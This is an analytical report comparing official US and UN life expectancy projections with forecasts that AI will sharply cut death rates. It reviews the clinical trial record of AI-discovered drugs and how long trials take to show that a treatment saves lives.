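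Life expectancy may never have risen as steadily as it seemed to. In *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, Jacques Vallin and France Meslé reexamined the data over a longer period and found that life expectancy rose faster while countries were bringing infectious diseases under control than during the later decline in heart disease.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude from data on 450 regions in 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019 that life expectancy hasn't reached its limit. The average yearly gain in life expectancy roughly halved, from about 100 days to 55 for men and from 72 to 35 for women. But it fell much less in the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, from 90 days in the 1990s to 77 in the 2010s for men and from 60 to 44 for women.

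This is good evidence against a ceiling on life expectancy but weaker evidence that the old trend has continued. A gain of 44 days a year is 1.2 years a decade, only half of Oeppen and Vaupel's rate for women. The leading group of regions also changes from year to year, and Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that progress has slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s.

Their results by age are stronger evidence against a biological cause of the slowdown. Progress slowed between ages 55 and 74, where women's risk of death fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. Between 75 and 84, the risk kept falling by around 1.5% a year for both sexes. If people were approaching a natural limit, progress should slow most among the very old. Smoking, alcohol and poor diet are more likely explanations for this pattern than a fixed lifespan. Progress has also stalled before. In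 the 1960s, many people thought that rich countries had little left to gain, but then deaths from heart disease began to fall.

Another part of the slowdown is permanent, because countries can't repeat the reductions in child deaths they have already made. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) compares people born between 1900 and 1938 with those born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In Switzerland, the paper's main example, more than half of the slowdown came from smaller gains before age five. Those gains have already been recorded, so a breakthrough in treating older people wouldn't change them.

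Even Oeppen and Vaupel's trend is slow compared with what the AI models assume. Because few people now die young, raising life expectancy by 2.5 years a decade would require death rates to fall by about 2.2% a year at every age, which would halve them in 31 years. Halving them at the pace seen among Japanese women in the 2010s would take about 55 years.

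## Official life expectancy projections against the AI forecasts

At the pace American government actuaries expect, death rates would take until about 2120 to halve, while in Jones's model AI halves them immediately. Amodei's 150-year lifespan and Bostrom's 1,400-year one far exceed any life expectancy in the official projections, even for 2100.

### What the official forecasters expect

The trustees of Social Security, the American public pension program, forecast life expectancy to the end of the century because longer lives mean more pension payments. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) gives their central projection, in which period life expectancy rises from 79.0 years in 2025 to 81.2 in 2050 and 85.3 in 2100. Cohort life expectancy is higher, at 84.3 years for babies born in 2026, 86.1 for those born in 2050 and 89.1 for those born in 2100.

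The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) also projects a slower and a faster decline in death rates. The trustees call the faster one "high-cost" because more people would live to collect pensions for longer. The first column of figures below comes from the report, and the other figures are calculated from it, except for the central life expectancy of 85.3. The other two life expectancies are rough estimates from the Gompertz formula.

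| Version | Yearly fall in death rates, 2025–2100 | Total fall by 2100 | Years to halve | Period life expectancy in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.25% | 17% | 277 | about 81 |
| Central | 0.73% | 42% | 95 | 85.3 |
| Fast | 1.28% | 62% | 54 | about 90 |

Other American agencies are slightly more optimistic. The Congressional Budget Office, in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), projects a period life expectancy of 82.3 years in 2056, compared with 81.7 in Social Security's central projection. The Census Bureau projects 83.8 for the same year, but it published that figure in 2023 and expected life expectancy to reach 80.2 by 2026, over a year higher than it now seems to be. Social Security projects a gain of 2.8 years between 2026 and 2056, the Congressional Budget Office 3.3 and the Census Bureau 3.6, each measured from the agency's own figure for 2026.

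UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the UN's main set of population forecasts, projects that global period life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. The world can gain years faster than the United States because poorer countries still have many child deaths to prevent. Even past life expectancy is uncertain. UN DESA puts the 2019 world figure at 72.6 years, while the World Health Organization puts it at 73.4, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). That 0.8-year gap equals about six years of gains at the pace the UN projects.

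Britain's Office for National Statistics expects more improvement in death rates than the American trustees do. Its cohort life expectancy for girls born in 2024 is 6.9 years above the period figure, while the trustees' gap for American girls is 5.0 years. British girls' life expectancy is about two years higher than American girls' at today's death rates, and almost four years higher under the two forecasts.

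### How they make the projections

The simplest method extrapolates past declines in death rates at each age. The Congressional Budget Office does this for every five-year age group. It assumes that death rates will fall at roughly the slow average pace of 2010 to 2019 until 2028, and then at the faster average pace of 1950 to 2019. The projection depends heavily on which years are used. Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter, who developed the best-known method of this kind, long used data from 1900 onward. In 2015 they suggested starting in 1950 instead, which gives somewhat faster progress for people over 65.

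Social Security's trustees rely more on judgment. They divide deaths into six groups of causes and five age groups, measure recent trends in each, and then choose how fast to assume death rates will fall from 2050 onward. They expect all the factors they credit for past declines, from antibiotics to rising living standards, to contribute much less over the next 75 years.

The trustees check these choices against a 2016 study in which medical researchers and clinicians at Johns Hopkins University forecast death rates up to 2040. For people aged 85 and over, the Hopkins experts expected deaths from heart and circulatory disease to fall by 0.5% to 0.6% a year, while the trustees assume 1.5%. The two groups roughly agree about cancer at those ages, with the trustees assuming a fall of 0.5% a year. At that rate, cancer deaths among the very old would take almost 140 years to halve, whereas Amodei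 expects cancer to be a thing of the past in less than ten years.

The UN adds probabilities to its projections, based on statistical models of how quickly life expectancy has changed in different countries. These probabilities are useful for describing ordinary uncertainty, but a model fitted to past changes gives very little weight to an event that has never happened.

Neither American agency mentions AI in its 2026 discussion of mortality. The Congressional Budget Office lists advances in medical technology among the things that could make its projection wrong. According to the Social Security Administration, the trustees think major medical breakthroughs will probably continue but doubt that society can keep paying for them at the past rate. Health spending grew from 5% of American GDP in 1960 to 18% in 2024.

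The trustees' view of aging conflicts with the AI forecasts. The oldest person on record lived to 122, and biologists have advised that people could live much longer only if medicine fundamentally changed the aging process. The trustees accept that this may be possible but see "no clear evidence that it will be achieved" within 75 years.

However, the record age may be a poor guide to the future. McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, studied deaths between ages 50 and 100 in 19 industrialized countries. They found that people born between about 1900 and 1950 are postponing death to an unprecedented extent, but are still too young to have broken any records. If they are right, the record could rise significantly in the coming decades even without AI.

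### Will anyone alive today belong to a generation that averages 100?

Andrade and colleagues, who found smaller gains for people born after 1938, used six forecasting methods, including the UN's. Four project death rates by calendar year, and the other two model each generation directly.

Among women born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods give a slower rise of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37% to 52%. No generation born by 2000 reaches an average of 100 in any of the forecasts. The results imply that women born in the leading country in 2000 will live very roughly 93 to 98 years on average.

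Methods like these have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of them on women born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. The Lee–Carter method missed by an average of 2.4 years. It now predicts that the next 20 generations will fall 3.0 years below the old trend, so an error of the same size could account for 79% of that shortfall. The most accurate method missed by only 0.4 years, or 13% of its predicted shortfall. For the typical country rather than the leading one, one method's past error was larger than the whole shortfall it now predicts. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

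The paper also recalculates the Swiss results with death rates falling twice as fast as forecast. Life expectancy then rises by 0.32 years per generation instead of 0.20, still well below the earlier 0.52. Doubling the pace is a reasonable test of ordinary forecasting error but much too mild a test for AI, because halving death rates in ten years requires a 6.7% yearly fall, about nine times the pace in Social Security's central projection. People born in 2000 won't turn 65 until 2065, so a medical breakthrough in the next few decades would reach them before most of their deaths.

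### The projections and the AI assumptions side by side

Jones's 200 years, Amodei's 150 and Bostrom's 1,400 are based on different assumptions about death rates, so comparing them directly is misleading. The table below converts each to a period life expectancy for Americans and to the yearly risk of death at age 80, which is now 4.6%.

| Projection or assumption | When | Period life expectancy | Yearly risk of death at 80 |
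|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rates | 2024 | 79.0 | 4.6% |
| Social Security, central | 2050 | 81.2 | about 3.8% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2056 | 82.3 | about 3.5% |
| Social Security, slow | 2100 | about 81 | about 3.8% |
| Social Security, central | 2100 | 85.3 | about 2.7% |
| Social Security, fast | 2100 | about 90 | about 1.9% |
| Jones: death rates halve at every age | As soon as AI is used | 86.8 | 2.3% |
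| Amodei: lifespan doubles | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | 150 | about 0.1% |
| Bostrom: everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | On the day of launch | about 1,400 | 0.07% |

The risks of death for the official projections are estimates, which assume that death rates among 80-year-olds fall as fast as expected for everyone over 65. The estimate for Amodei's forecast assumes that most of the extra years come from slower aging.

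Applied to a real population, Jones's assumption lies between the central and fast projections for 2100. The trustees and Jones therefore disagree much more about how soon death rates will fall than about how far. Amodei's and Bostrom's figures are far from every official one but close to each other at age 80. The life expectancies they imply, 150 and 1,400 years, differ because of death rates at later ages. If people aged at about half their present speed, their risk of death would still rise, passing 2% a year at around 160, whereas in Bostrom's model it never rises.

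Death rates are likely to fall even without advanced AI, which affects how much a halving would add to life expectancy. Social Security's central projection already gives a baby born in 2026 a cohort life expectancy of 84.3 years. If death rates halved today and then never improved again, the baby would gain only two and a half years. If the halving came on top of the progress that Social Security's trustees already expect, the baby's life expectancy would be around 92. A sudden halving does more for older people, who have less time to benefit from gradual progress. Someone aged 65 could expect another 25.2 years instead of 20.5.

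### Forecasts between the two

Social Security's fast projection is a reasonable stand-in for a modest AI effect, though the trustees didn't design it as one. From 2050 onward, death rates from each cause fall twice as fast in this projection as in the central one. Anyone who expects AI to double the pace of medical progress could therefore use its life expectancy of about 90 in 2100 as a starting point.

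The Gompertz formula gives the effect of larger accelerations if we assume that death rates fall by the same percentage at every age. If death rates fell five times as fast as in the central projection over the 75 years to 2100, life expectancy would reach about 110. If they fell ten times as fast, it would reach a little over 140, still short of the 150 that Amodei thinks powerful AI might achieve in a decade.

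Experts have tended to expect somewhat faster progress than the trustees assume. Two panels of outside specialists, in 2015 and 2019, recommended assuming that death rates will fall by 1% a year in the long run, the same as the average since 1900. The second panel also advised the trustees to expect little or no improvement in the near term, which proved right even leaving aside the pandemic that followed.

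The Hopkins survey of experts is ten years old, and an earlier survey of actuaries, demographers, biologists and economists dates from a 1997 seminar. Neither included questions about AI. The panels' 1% is also a judgment about ordinary progress, so it doesn't show how much faster medical experts think AI could make death rates fall.

### How much weight to give each side

The official forecasters have the better evidence for the next ten or twenty years. They work from more than a century of death records, explain their assumptions and publish corrections. Demographers who set ceilings on life expectancy were repeatedly too pessimistic, but recent American forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2025, the trustees projected a life expectancy of 79.3 years for 2026, and a year later they lowered the figure to 78.9.

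The trustees' projections are a much weaker guide to whether AI could cause a sudden break in the trend. Extrapolation would miss a treatment for aging, just as it would have missed the arrival of antibiotics. The trustees describe their three scenarios only as "a reasonable range of future income and cost" for the pension program, so the range between the slow and fast projections doesn't measure how likely such a treatment is.

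Amodei and Bostrom allow for a break from past trends, but neither fits a model to data on death rates or estimates how likely the predicted lifespan is. Jones's halving of death rates is only a scenario. Without probabilities, the official projections can't simply be averaged with the AI figures. A 10% chance of a 150-year life by 2050 would raise the expected figure by about seven years, more than the entire gain the trustees project by 2100, but nobody has justified using 10% rather than 1% or 30%.

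If AI starts to cut death rates quickly, the official projections will be slow to reflect it. The trustees set their starting trends using 12 years of data and left their long-run rates of decline unchanged in 2026. Death records would show the change sooner. Among Americans over 65, the death rate has fallen by about 0.6% a year since 2009, so a fall of 6 or 7% a year for several years would be easy to see if it weren't a recovery from a pandemic.

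## The trial record of AI-discovered drugs

No AI-discovered drug has yet won full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Three are in phase 3 trials or have finished them. Completely curing the diseases these three drugs treat would add less than two months to the average American life, compared with nearly eight years from halving every death rate.

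New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests whether a drug is safe, phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 seeks proof in larger groups. Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. AI can help researchers find the target, design a molecule that acts on it, or predict how the molecule will behave in the body. There is no agreed standard for how much of this work AI must do before a drug counts as "AI-discovered".

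### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the drugs that best fit the label "AI-discovered", because researchers used AI to find both its target and its molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

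Insilico's software combined data from scarred tissue with biological networks, scientific papers and patents, and gave extra weight to proteins linked to aging. It ranked a little-studied protein called TNIK first among the possible targets of its type. A second program then generated molecules to block TNIK. The molecules had to bond with one part of the protein and fill a deep pocket in it, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

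*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the work from target to drug candidate took roughly 18 months. Insilico says this work usually takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. The paper also reports a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 people in each group. The trial mainly tested safety. Insilico reports that side effects were about equally common in every group, and the review mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium. Lung capacity, measured as the amount of air a patient can force out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo.

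These averages are very uncertain because the groups were small. For the placebo group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL, according to the medical news site AJMC. If the average for the highest dose is about as uncertain, the 119 mL difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 136 mL, so chance could explain it. Patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing, but the other quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive. The researchers called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups.

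Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico skipped phase 2b, normally a larger test of whether a drug works and at what dose, and went to phase 3 in China. The first patient received the drug in September 2026. About 320 people at 47 centers will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and AIAIAI.FYI's tracker lists an estimated date of October 2029 for the main results. One of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

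### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It is a pill for psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly skin patches, and works by blocking TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda now owns it.

In two phase 3 trials, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Pharmacally's *Takeda’s Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results*. The share was 11% to 13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. AJMC (2026) reported that more than 90% of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60.

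Takeda also tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu, a pill that blocks the same protein. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's phase 3 data cover nearly 3,000 patients, so the evidence that zasocitinib works is far better than the evidence for rentosertib.

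It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Nimbus worked on the drug from 2016 with Schrödinger, a company that makes software for simulating molecules. According to Schrödinger (2024), they began with the part of TYK2 that existing drugs in the same family target, but switched to another part after other researchers published promising results. Their main tool, FEP+, uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Nimbus combined such simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

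Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, objects to calling it the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI. Takeda's Graham Heap gave AI more credit in an interview with Dermatology Times, saying it can "massively increase the throughput" of compounds that researchers design and screen. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a medical review, calls the drug "AI-designed".

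These descriptions are compatible, because machine learning helped Nimbus search for a molecule but scientists already knew the target. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) argues that the label "AI drug discovery" covers very different kinds of organization, and separates companies that build AI tools from those like Nimbus, which combine computation with biology, chemistry and laboratory experiments. Approval for zasocitinib would be good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better drug for a known target. It would provide little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat disease, which large falls in death rates would probably require.

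The same is true of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate Biomedicines. The company says it "optimized" the drug with AI to bind very tightly to TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways, and to stay in the body longer. Patients would need an injection only every six months. Doctors can already prescribe tezepelumab, another antibody against TSLP, which patients usually receive every four weeks. The main benefit of GB-0895 may therefore be fewer injections, unless it also works better.

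Generate is running two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people. The first patient received the drug in January 2026, and the main results should come in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Failures and delays

Other AI-discovered drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The drug, VRG50635, never got past an early-stage trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). BenevolentAI's eczema drug, BEN-2293, seemed safe in a phase 2a trial in 2023 but didn't reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo.

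Recursion uses machine learning to analyze images of cells and look for compounds that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones. In May 2025, the company announced it was dropping three drugs that had reached human trials. The most advanced, REC-994, was for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. Brain scans from a phase 2 trial of 62 patients had suggested that the highest dose might shrink these clusters, but longer follow-up didn't confirm it. The other two drugs were for a rare inherited tumor disease and for infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*.

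REC-994 is a reason for caution about rentosertib, because both drugs produced encouraging secondary results in small phase 2 trials that mainly tested safety. Rentosertib may do better than REC-994, but such results often disappear with more patients or more time.

Isomorphic Labs, which Demis Hassabis founded in 2021, has yet to announce its first human trial. In January 2025, Hassabis expected trials to begin by the end of that year, and the company later moved the target to the end of 2026. On November 17, 2026, it announced $5 billion in new funding, reported good preclinical results, and said the money would help move its first programs "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

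A year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't mean the drugs are bad. But after five years of developing drugs, one of the best-funded companies in the field still hasn't produced any evidence of how they work in people.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The best-known count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They looked at drugs from companies built around AI and found that 80% to 90% succeeded in phase 1, but only about 40% in phase 2. These percentages come from just 24 drugs that had finished phase 1 and 10 that had finished phase 2. The table compares them with the FDA's rough figures for all drugs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

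| | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Success rate | Range consistent with the count | All drugs, FDA estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | about 70% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | about 33% |

If AI-discovered drugs were no better than others, 24 of them would do this well in phase 1 only about 4% of the time, so they may have a real advantage. The phase 2 result is no evidence of an advantage, because ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well 43% of the time. Jayatunga and colleagues also concluded that the phase 2 rate was similar to the industry's historical average. For phase 1, they used a lower historical average than the FDA's 70%, which makes the advantage look larger.

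The way the drugs were selected may also make AI look more successful than it is. The study chose them by the type of company that developed them, so AI may have contributed little to some. Others were existing compounds being tested for a new disease, or were aimed at familiar targets, and such drugs are less likely to cause unexpected harm in phase 1. Small companies that depend on investors also have a strong reason to call a phase 1 trial a success and move to phase 2, even when the drug is unpromising.

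AI may help more in phase 1 than in phase 2 because phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and whether enough of it reaches the blood. AI can learn a lot about this from data on other molecules. Phase 2 also tests the theory of the disease. A drug can block its target perfectly and still fail because the target has little to do with why people are ill. Bilodeau wrote in July 2026 that AI drugs tend to do better in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage in later trials.

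Even if both success rates are accurate, they would lower death rates only modestly. About 35% of AI-discovered drugs would pass phases 1 and 2, compared with 23% of all drugs, so about one and a half times as many would reach phase 3. If new treatments therefore arrived one and a half times as fast, and if they account for half of the 1% yearly fall in American death rates, the yearly fall would become 1.25%. Death rates would then take about 55 years to halve instead of 69.

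If every drug passed the first two phases, more than four times as many would reach phase 3. On the same assumptions, and if drugs failed phase 3 as often as they do now, death rates would still take about 26 years to halve. To halve them in ten years, AI would also have to produce many more candidates, or drugs that save far more lives than the average new drug.

### What complete cures would do to death rates

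The share of deaths that a disease causes sets a limit on how many lives a drug for it can save. In the next table, the shares are rough estimates for the United States. The last column multiplies each share by the years that people who die of the disease typically lose:

| Disease | Drug | Share of American deaths | Time a complete cure would add to the average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | Zasocitinib | close to zero | almost none |
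| Asthma | GB-0895 | 0.1% | about 10 days |
| ALS | VRG50635 (failed) | 0.2% | about 12 days |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | Rentosertib | at most about 1% | up to 6 weeks |

The figure for pulmonary fibrosis is deliberately high. Even so, a complete cure would lower the overall death rate by no more than it has fallen in an average year since 1900. Halving the death rate would take about fifty cures for different diseases that each lowered it as much. Nobody expects rentosertib to be a complete cure. If it halved the risk of dying from pulmonary fibrosis, the gain would be three weeks at most.

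The estimate for psoriasis may be slightly too low. People with severe psoriasis die younger on average, partly because of heart disease, and a drug that reduces inflammation throughout the body might prevent some of those deaths. But Takeda's trials were designed to measure skin symptoms, not survival.

These drugs aren't evidence for the large fall in death rates that Jones, Bostrom and Amodei describe, but they can still be very valuable to patients. Clear skin or easier breathing makes life much better, and a drug that gave someone with pulmonary fibrosis another ten years would be a remarkable achievement.

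Isomorphic's own programs could eventually matter more because they include cancer drugs, and curing all cancers would add 2.6 years to the average life. But a single drug usually treats only some patients with a few types of cancer. A drug that prevented a tenth of all cancer deaths would be among the most successful ever made, and it would add about three months.

AI may already have saved more lives by finding a new use for an old drug than by discovering new ones. In February 2020, BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The British RECOVERY trial later tested it in about 8,000 hospital patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those who received baricitinib had died, compared with 14% of the others. The FDA approved this use in 2022. Baricitinib doesn't count as an AI-discovered drug because chemists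 had developed it years earlier for another disease, which is also why it reached COVID-19 patients so quickly.

### Were these drugs made with AI that was too weak?

Optimists can reply that this record reflects old technology. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, and Insilico designed rentosertib before the phase 1 trials whose results it published in 2024. AI has improved a lot since then. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs introduced a drug design system that it says is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, its 2024 predecessor, on a difficult test of predicting how drug molecules fit into proteins. Dubach writes in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that the system can generate in seconds what used to take days of physics-based simulation.

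This is a good reason not to treat a 40% success rate in phase 2 as a limit. But drugs from the newer systems have no trial results yet, so predicting how well they will work in patients would be just as wrong. The published improvements are also mostly in designing molecules, where AI already seemed to help, rather than in working out which targets matter.

AI has a mixed record in choosing what to treat and how. Rentosertib looks promising, but Verge's ALS drug and REC-994, which also began with AI-guided searches for a treatment, both failed. Isomorphic seems to recognize that good molecules aren't enough, as it plans to spend some of its new funding on understanding how diseases work, including through partnerships. More capable AI might do this much better by drawing on the whole scientific literature and planning experiments to test its ideas. If so, phase 2 success rates should rise.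 About 25 completed trials would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 60% from the ordinary 33%.

Those results will take years, even if the AI is already good enough. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, about seven years will have passed since Nimbus identified the compound. At that pace, a drug identified today would reach patients around the end of 2033. Amodei predicts that AI will end the major diseases in less than a decade. That leaves time for only one such cycle, so most of the cures would have to be among the drug candidates identified in the next few years.

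## How long it takes to show that a treatment saves lives

A successful drug takes about ten years to get from its first human trial to approval, and about nine in ten drugs that enter trials are never approved. If AI could do all the laboratory work instantly, the time from an idea to an approved drug would fall by only about a quarter.

### From an idea to fewer deaths

A new drug goes through laboratory work that ends with tests on cells and animals, then three phases of human trials, then a regulator's review. Death rates fall only in the last stage, uptake, when doctors begin to prescribe the drug and patients take it.

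*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced more than 21,000 compounds through trials between 2000 and 2015. The median trial lasted 1.6 years in phase 1, 2.9 years in phase 2 and 3.8 years in phase 3. Cancer drugs typically spent 13.1 years in trials, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years in other fields.

Drugs also spend time waiting between trials, and these gaps recently grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drugmakers, gives a median of 10 years for clinical development in 2025. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, puts the average time from phase 1 to approval at 10.5 years.

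Estimates of success rates vary more. Wong and colleagues found that 13.8% of programs, each testing one drug against one disease, ended in approval. BIO's figure for 2011 to 2020 is 7.9%, and Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Much of the difference arises because Wong and colleagues assumed that any drug that reached phase 3 with no record of a phase 2 trial had passed phase 2. The rate in their data is 6.9% if only recorded trials are counted.

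Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate. In Norstella's figures, 47% of drugs pass phase 1, 28% of those pass phase 2, and 55% of the drugs that reach phase 3 pass it. Regulators eventually approve 92% of the drugs that companies submit. The odds also depend on the disease. Wong and colleagues found that a third of vaccines for infectious diseases succeeded, compared with a quarter of drugs for the heart and circulation and only 3.4% of cancer drugs, the lowest rate. Cancer drugs also have the longest trials, and cancer causes a fifth of American deaths.

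### If discovery took no time

The next table shows illustrative calculations for ten candidate drugs that enter trials together for the same disease. The calculations assume four years of laboratory work, 9.5 years of trials and a year of review, and use BIO's 7.9% chance of success for each drug. If all ten fail, the researchers return to the laboratory and start again with another ten.

| | Today | Instant discovery | Instant discovery and twice the success rate |
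|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 4 years | 0 | 0 |
| Human trials | 9.5 years | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Review | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Time to approval if a drug in the first batch works | 14.5 years | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |
| Chance that one does | 56% | 56% | 82% |
| Average time to approval, including repeat batches | 26 years | 19 years | 13 years |

Instant discovery cuts the time by 28%. Doubling the success rate as well doesn't speed up a drug that would have worked anyway, but it makes a second batch much less likely, so the average time falls by half. The real gain from a higher success rate would probably be smaller. Companies start new drugs before a whole batch has failed, so they lose less time to failures than the table suggests. Drugs for the same disease also tend to fail together when they are based on the same mistaken theory of its cause, and doubling the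 success rate would then help only if AI corrected the theory.

None of these totals includes the time it takes for a new treatment to come into use. Amodei is optimistic about this stage because people generally use new medicines once they exist. If it took another five years, instant discovery would shorten the total time by only 21%.

Testing may become the main source of delay in other sciences too. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

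### What SELECT needed to test semaglutide

The SELECT trial shows how much work it can take to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Novo Nordisk wanted to know whether semaglutide, its weekly injection already used to treat diabetes, also protected overweight people who had heart disease but not diabetes.

Lincoff and colleagues (2023) enrolled 17,604 patients at 804 sites in 41 countries. Half received semaglutide and half a placebo. All were at least 45 and had already had a heart attack, a stroke or symptoms of blocked arteries in their limbs. The researchers recruited patients from October 2018 to March 2021 and followed them for an average of 3.3 years. They published the results in November 2023, five years after the first patient joined.

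In the semaglutide group, 569 patients (6.5%) had a heart attack or stroke, or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 701 (8.0%) on placebo. After accounting for when these events happened, semaglutide cut the risk by 20% (95% confidence interval 10% to 28%).

The evidence on deaths alone was weaker. Cardiovascular disease killed 223 patients on semaglutide and 262 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.07). The death rate from all causes was 19% lower with semaglutide, and the confidence interval for the reduction excluded zero. But the researchers had planned to test total deaths only if the result for cardiovascular deaths was conclusive, so they couldn't count this as confirmed. After five years and with more than 17,000 patients, the trial had shown that semaglutide prevents cardiovascular events but had not proved, by its own rules, that it saves lives.

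More than a quarter of the patients on semaglutide also stopped taking it before the trial ended. The 20% is an average over everyone assigned to the drug, including those who stopped.

### Larger effects need fewer patients

The precision of a trial like SELECT depends mainly on the number of events, meaning heart attacks, strokes or deaths, and much less on the number of patients. For two equal groups and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of events required is about

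d = 42/(ln HR)²

HR, the hazard ratio, is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo. Lincoff and colleagues planned to detect a 17% cut in risk, which is an HR of 0.83, and the formula gives about 1,210 events for that. They set their minimum at 1,225. They expected 2.2% of patients on placebo to have an event each year, so they needed about 17,500 people.

Because the logarithm is squared, an effect twice as large needs roughly a quarter as many events. The table applies the formula to a trial of the same size. It assumes that everyone joins on the same day and that the drug works immediately:

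| Cut in risk | Events needed | Time for 17,500 patients to have them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 | 10 years |
| 17% | 1,210 | 3.4 years |
| 30% | 330 | 1 year |
| 50% | 88 | under 4 months |
| 75% | 22 | about 5 weeks |

### How Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on December 11. The vaccine's phase 3 trial had started in late July with about 43,000 volunteers. By November, 170 of them had fallen ill with Covid-19, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

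An effect that large is easy to detect, but other factors also contributed to the speed. People on placebo caught Covid-19 at a rate of about 7% a year, three times the rate of events that the SELECT researchers had planned for. At that rate, a trial of 43,000 people would have recorded the required 1,210 cases in about five months even if the vaccine had prevented only 17% of infections. Governments also paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which let companies overlap the trial phases and start manufacturing early. Researchers had already done much of the laboratory work during years of studying mRNA and coronaviruses.

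The trial measured infections with symptoms, and too few volunteers died to show whether the vaccine saved lives. Researchers could measure its effect on deaths only later, as millions of people received it. The FDA fully approved the vaccine in August 2021.

### Are trials slow because most drugs barely work?

Amodei argues that trials are slow in large part because they have to test drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug, he says, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to weigh the benefit against the harm. Drugs that work really well get through trials faster. His example is the mRNA vaccines, which he says took nine months and arguably should have taken two. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that better drugs might bring trials down to one year.

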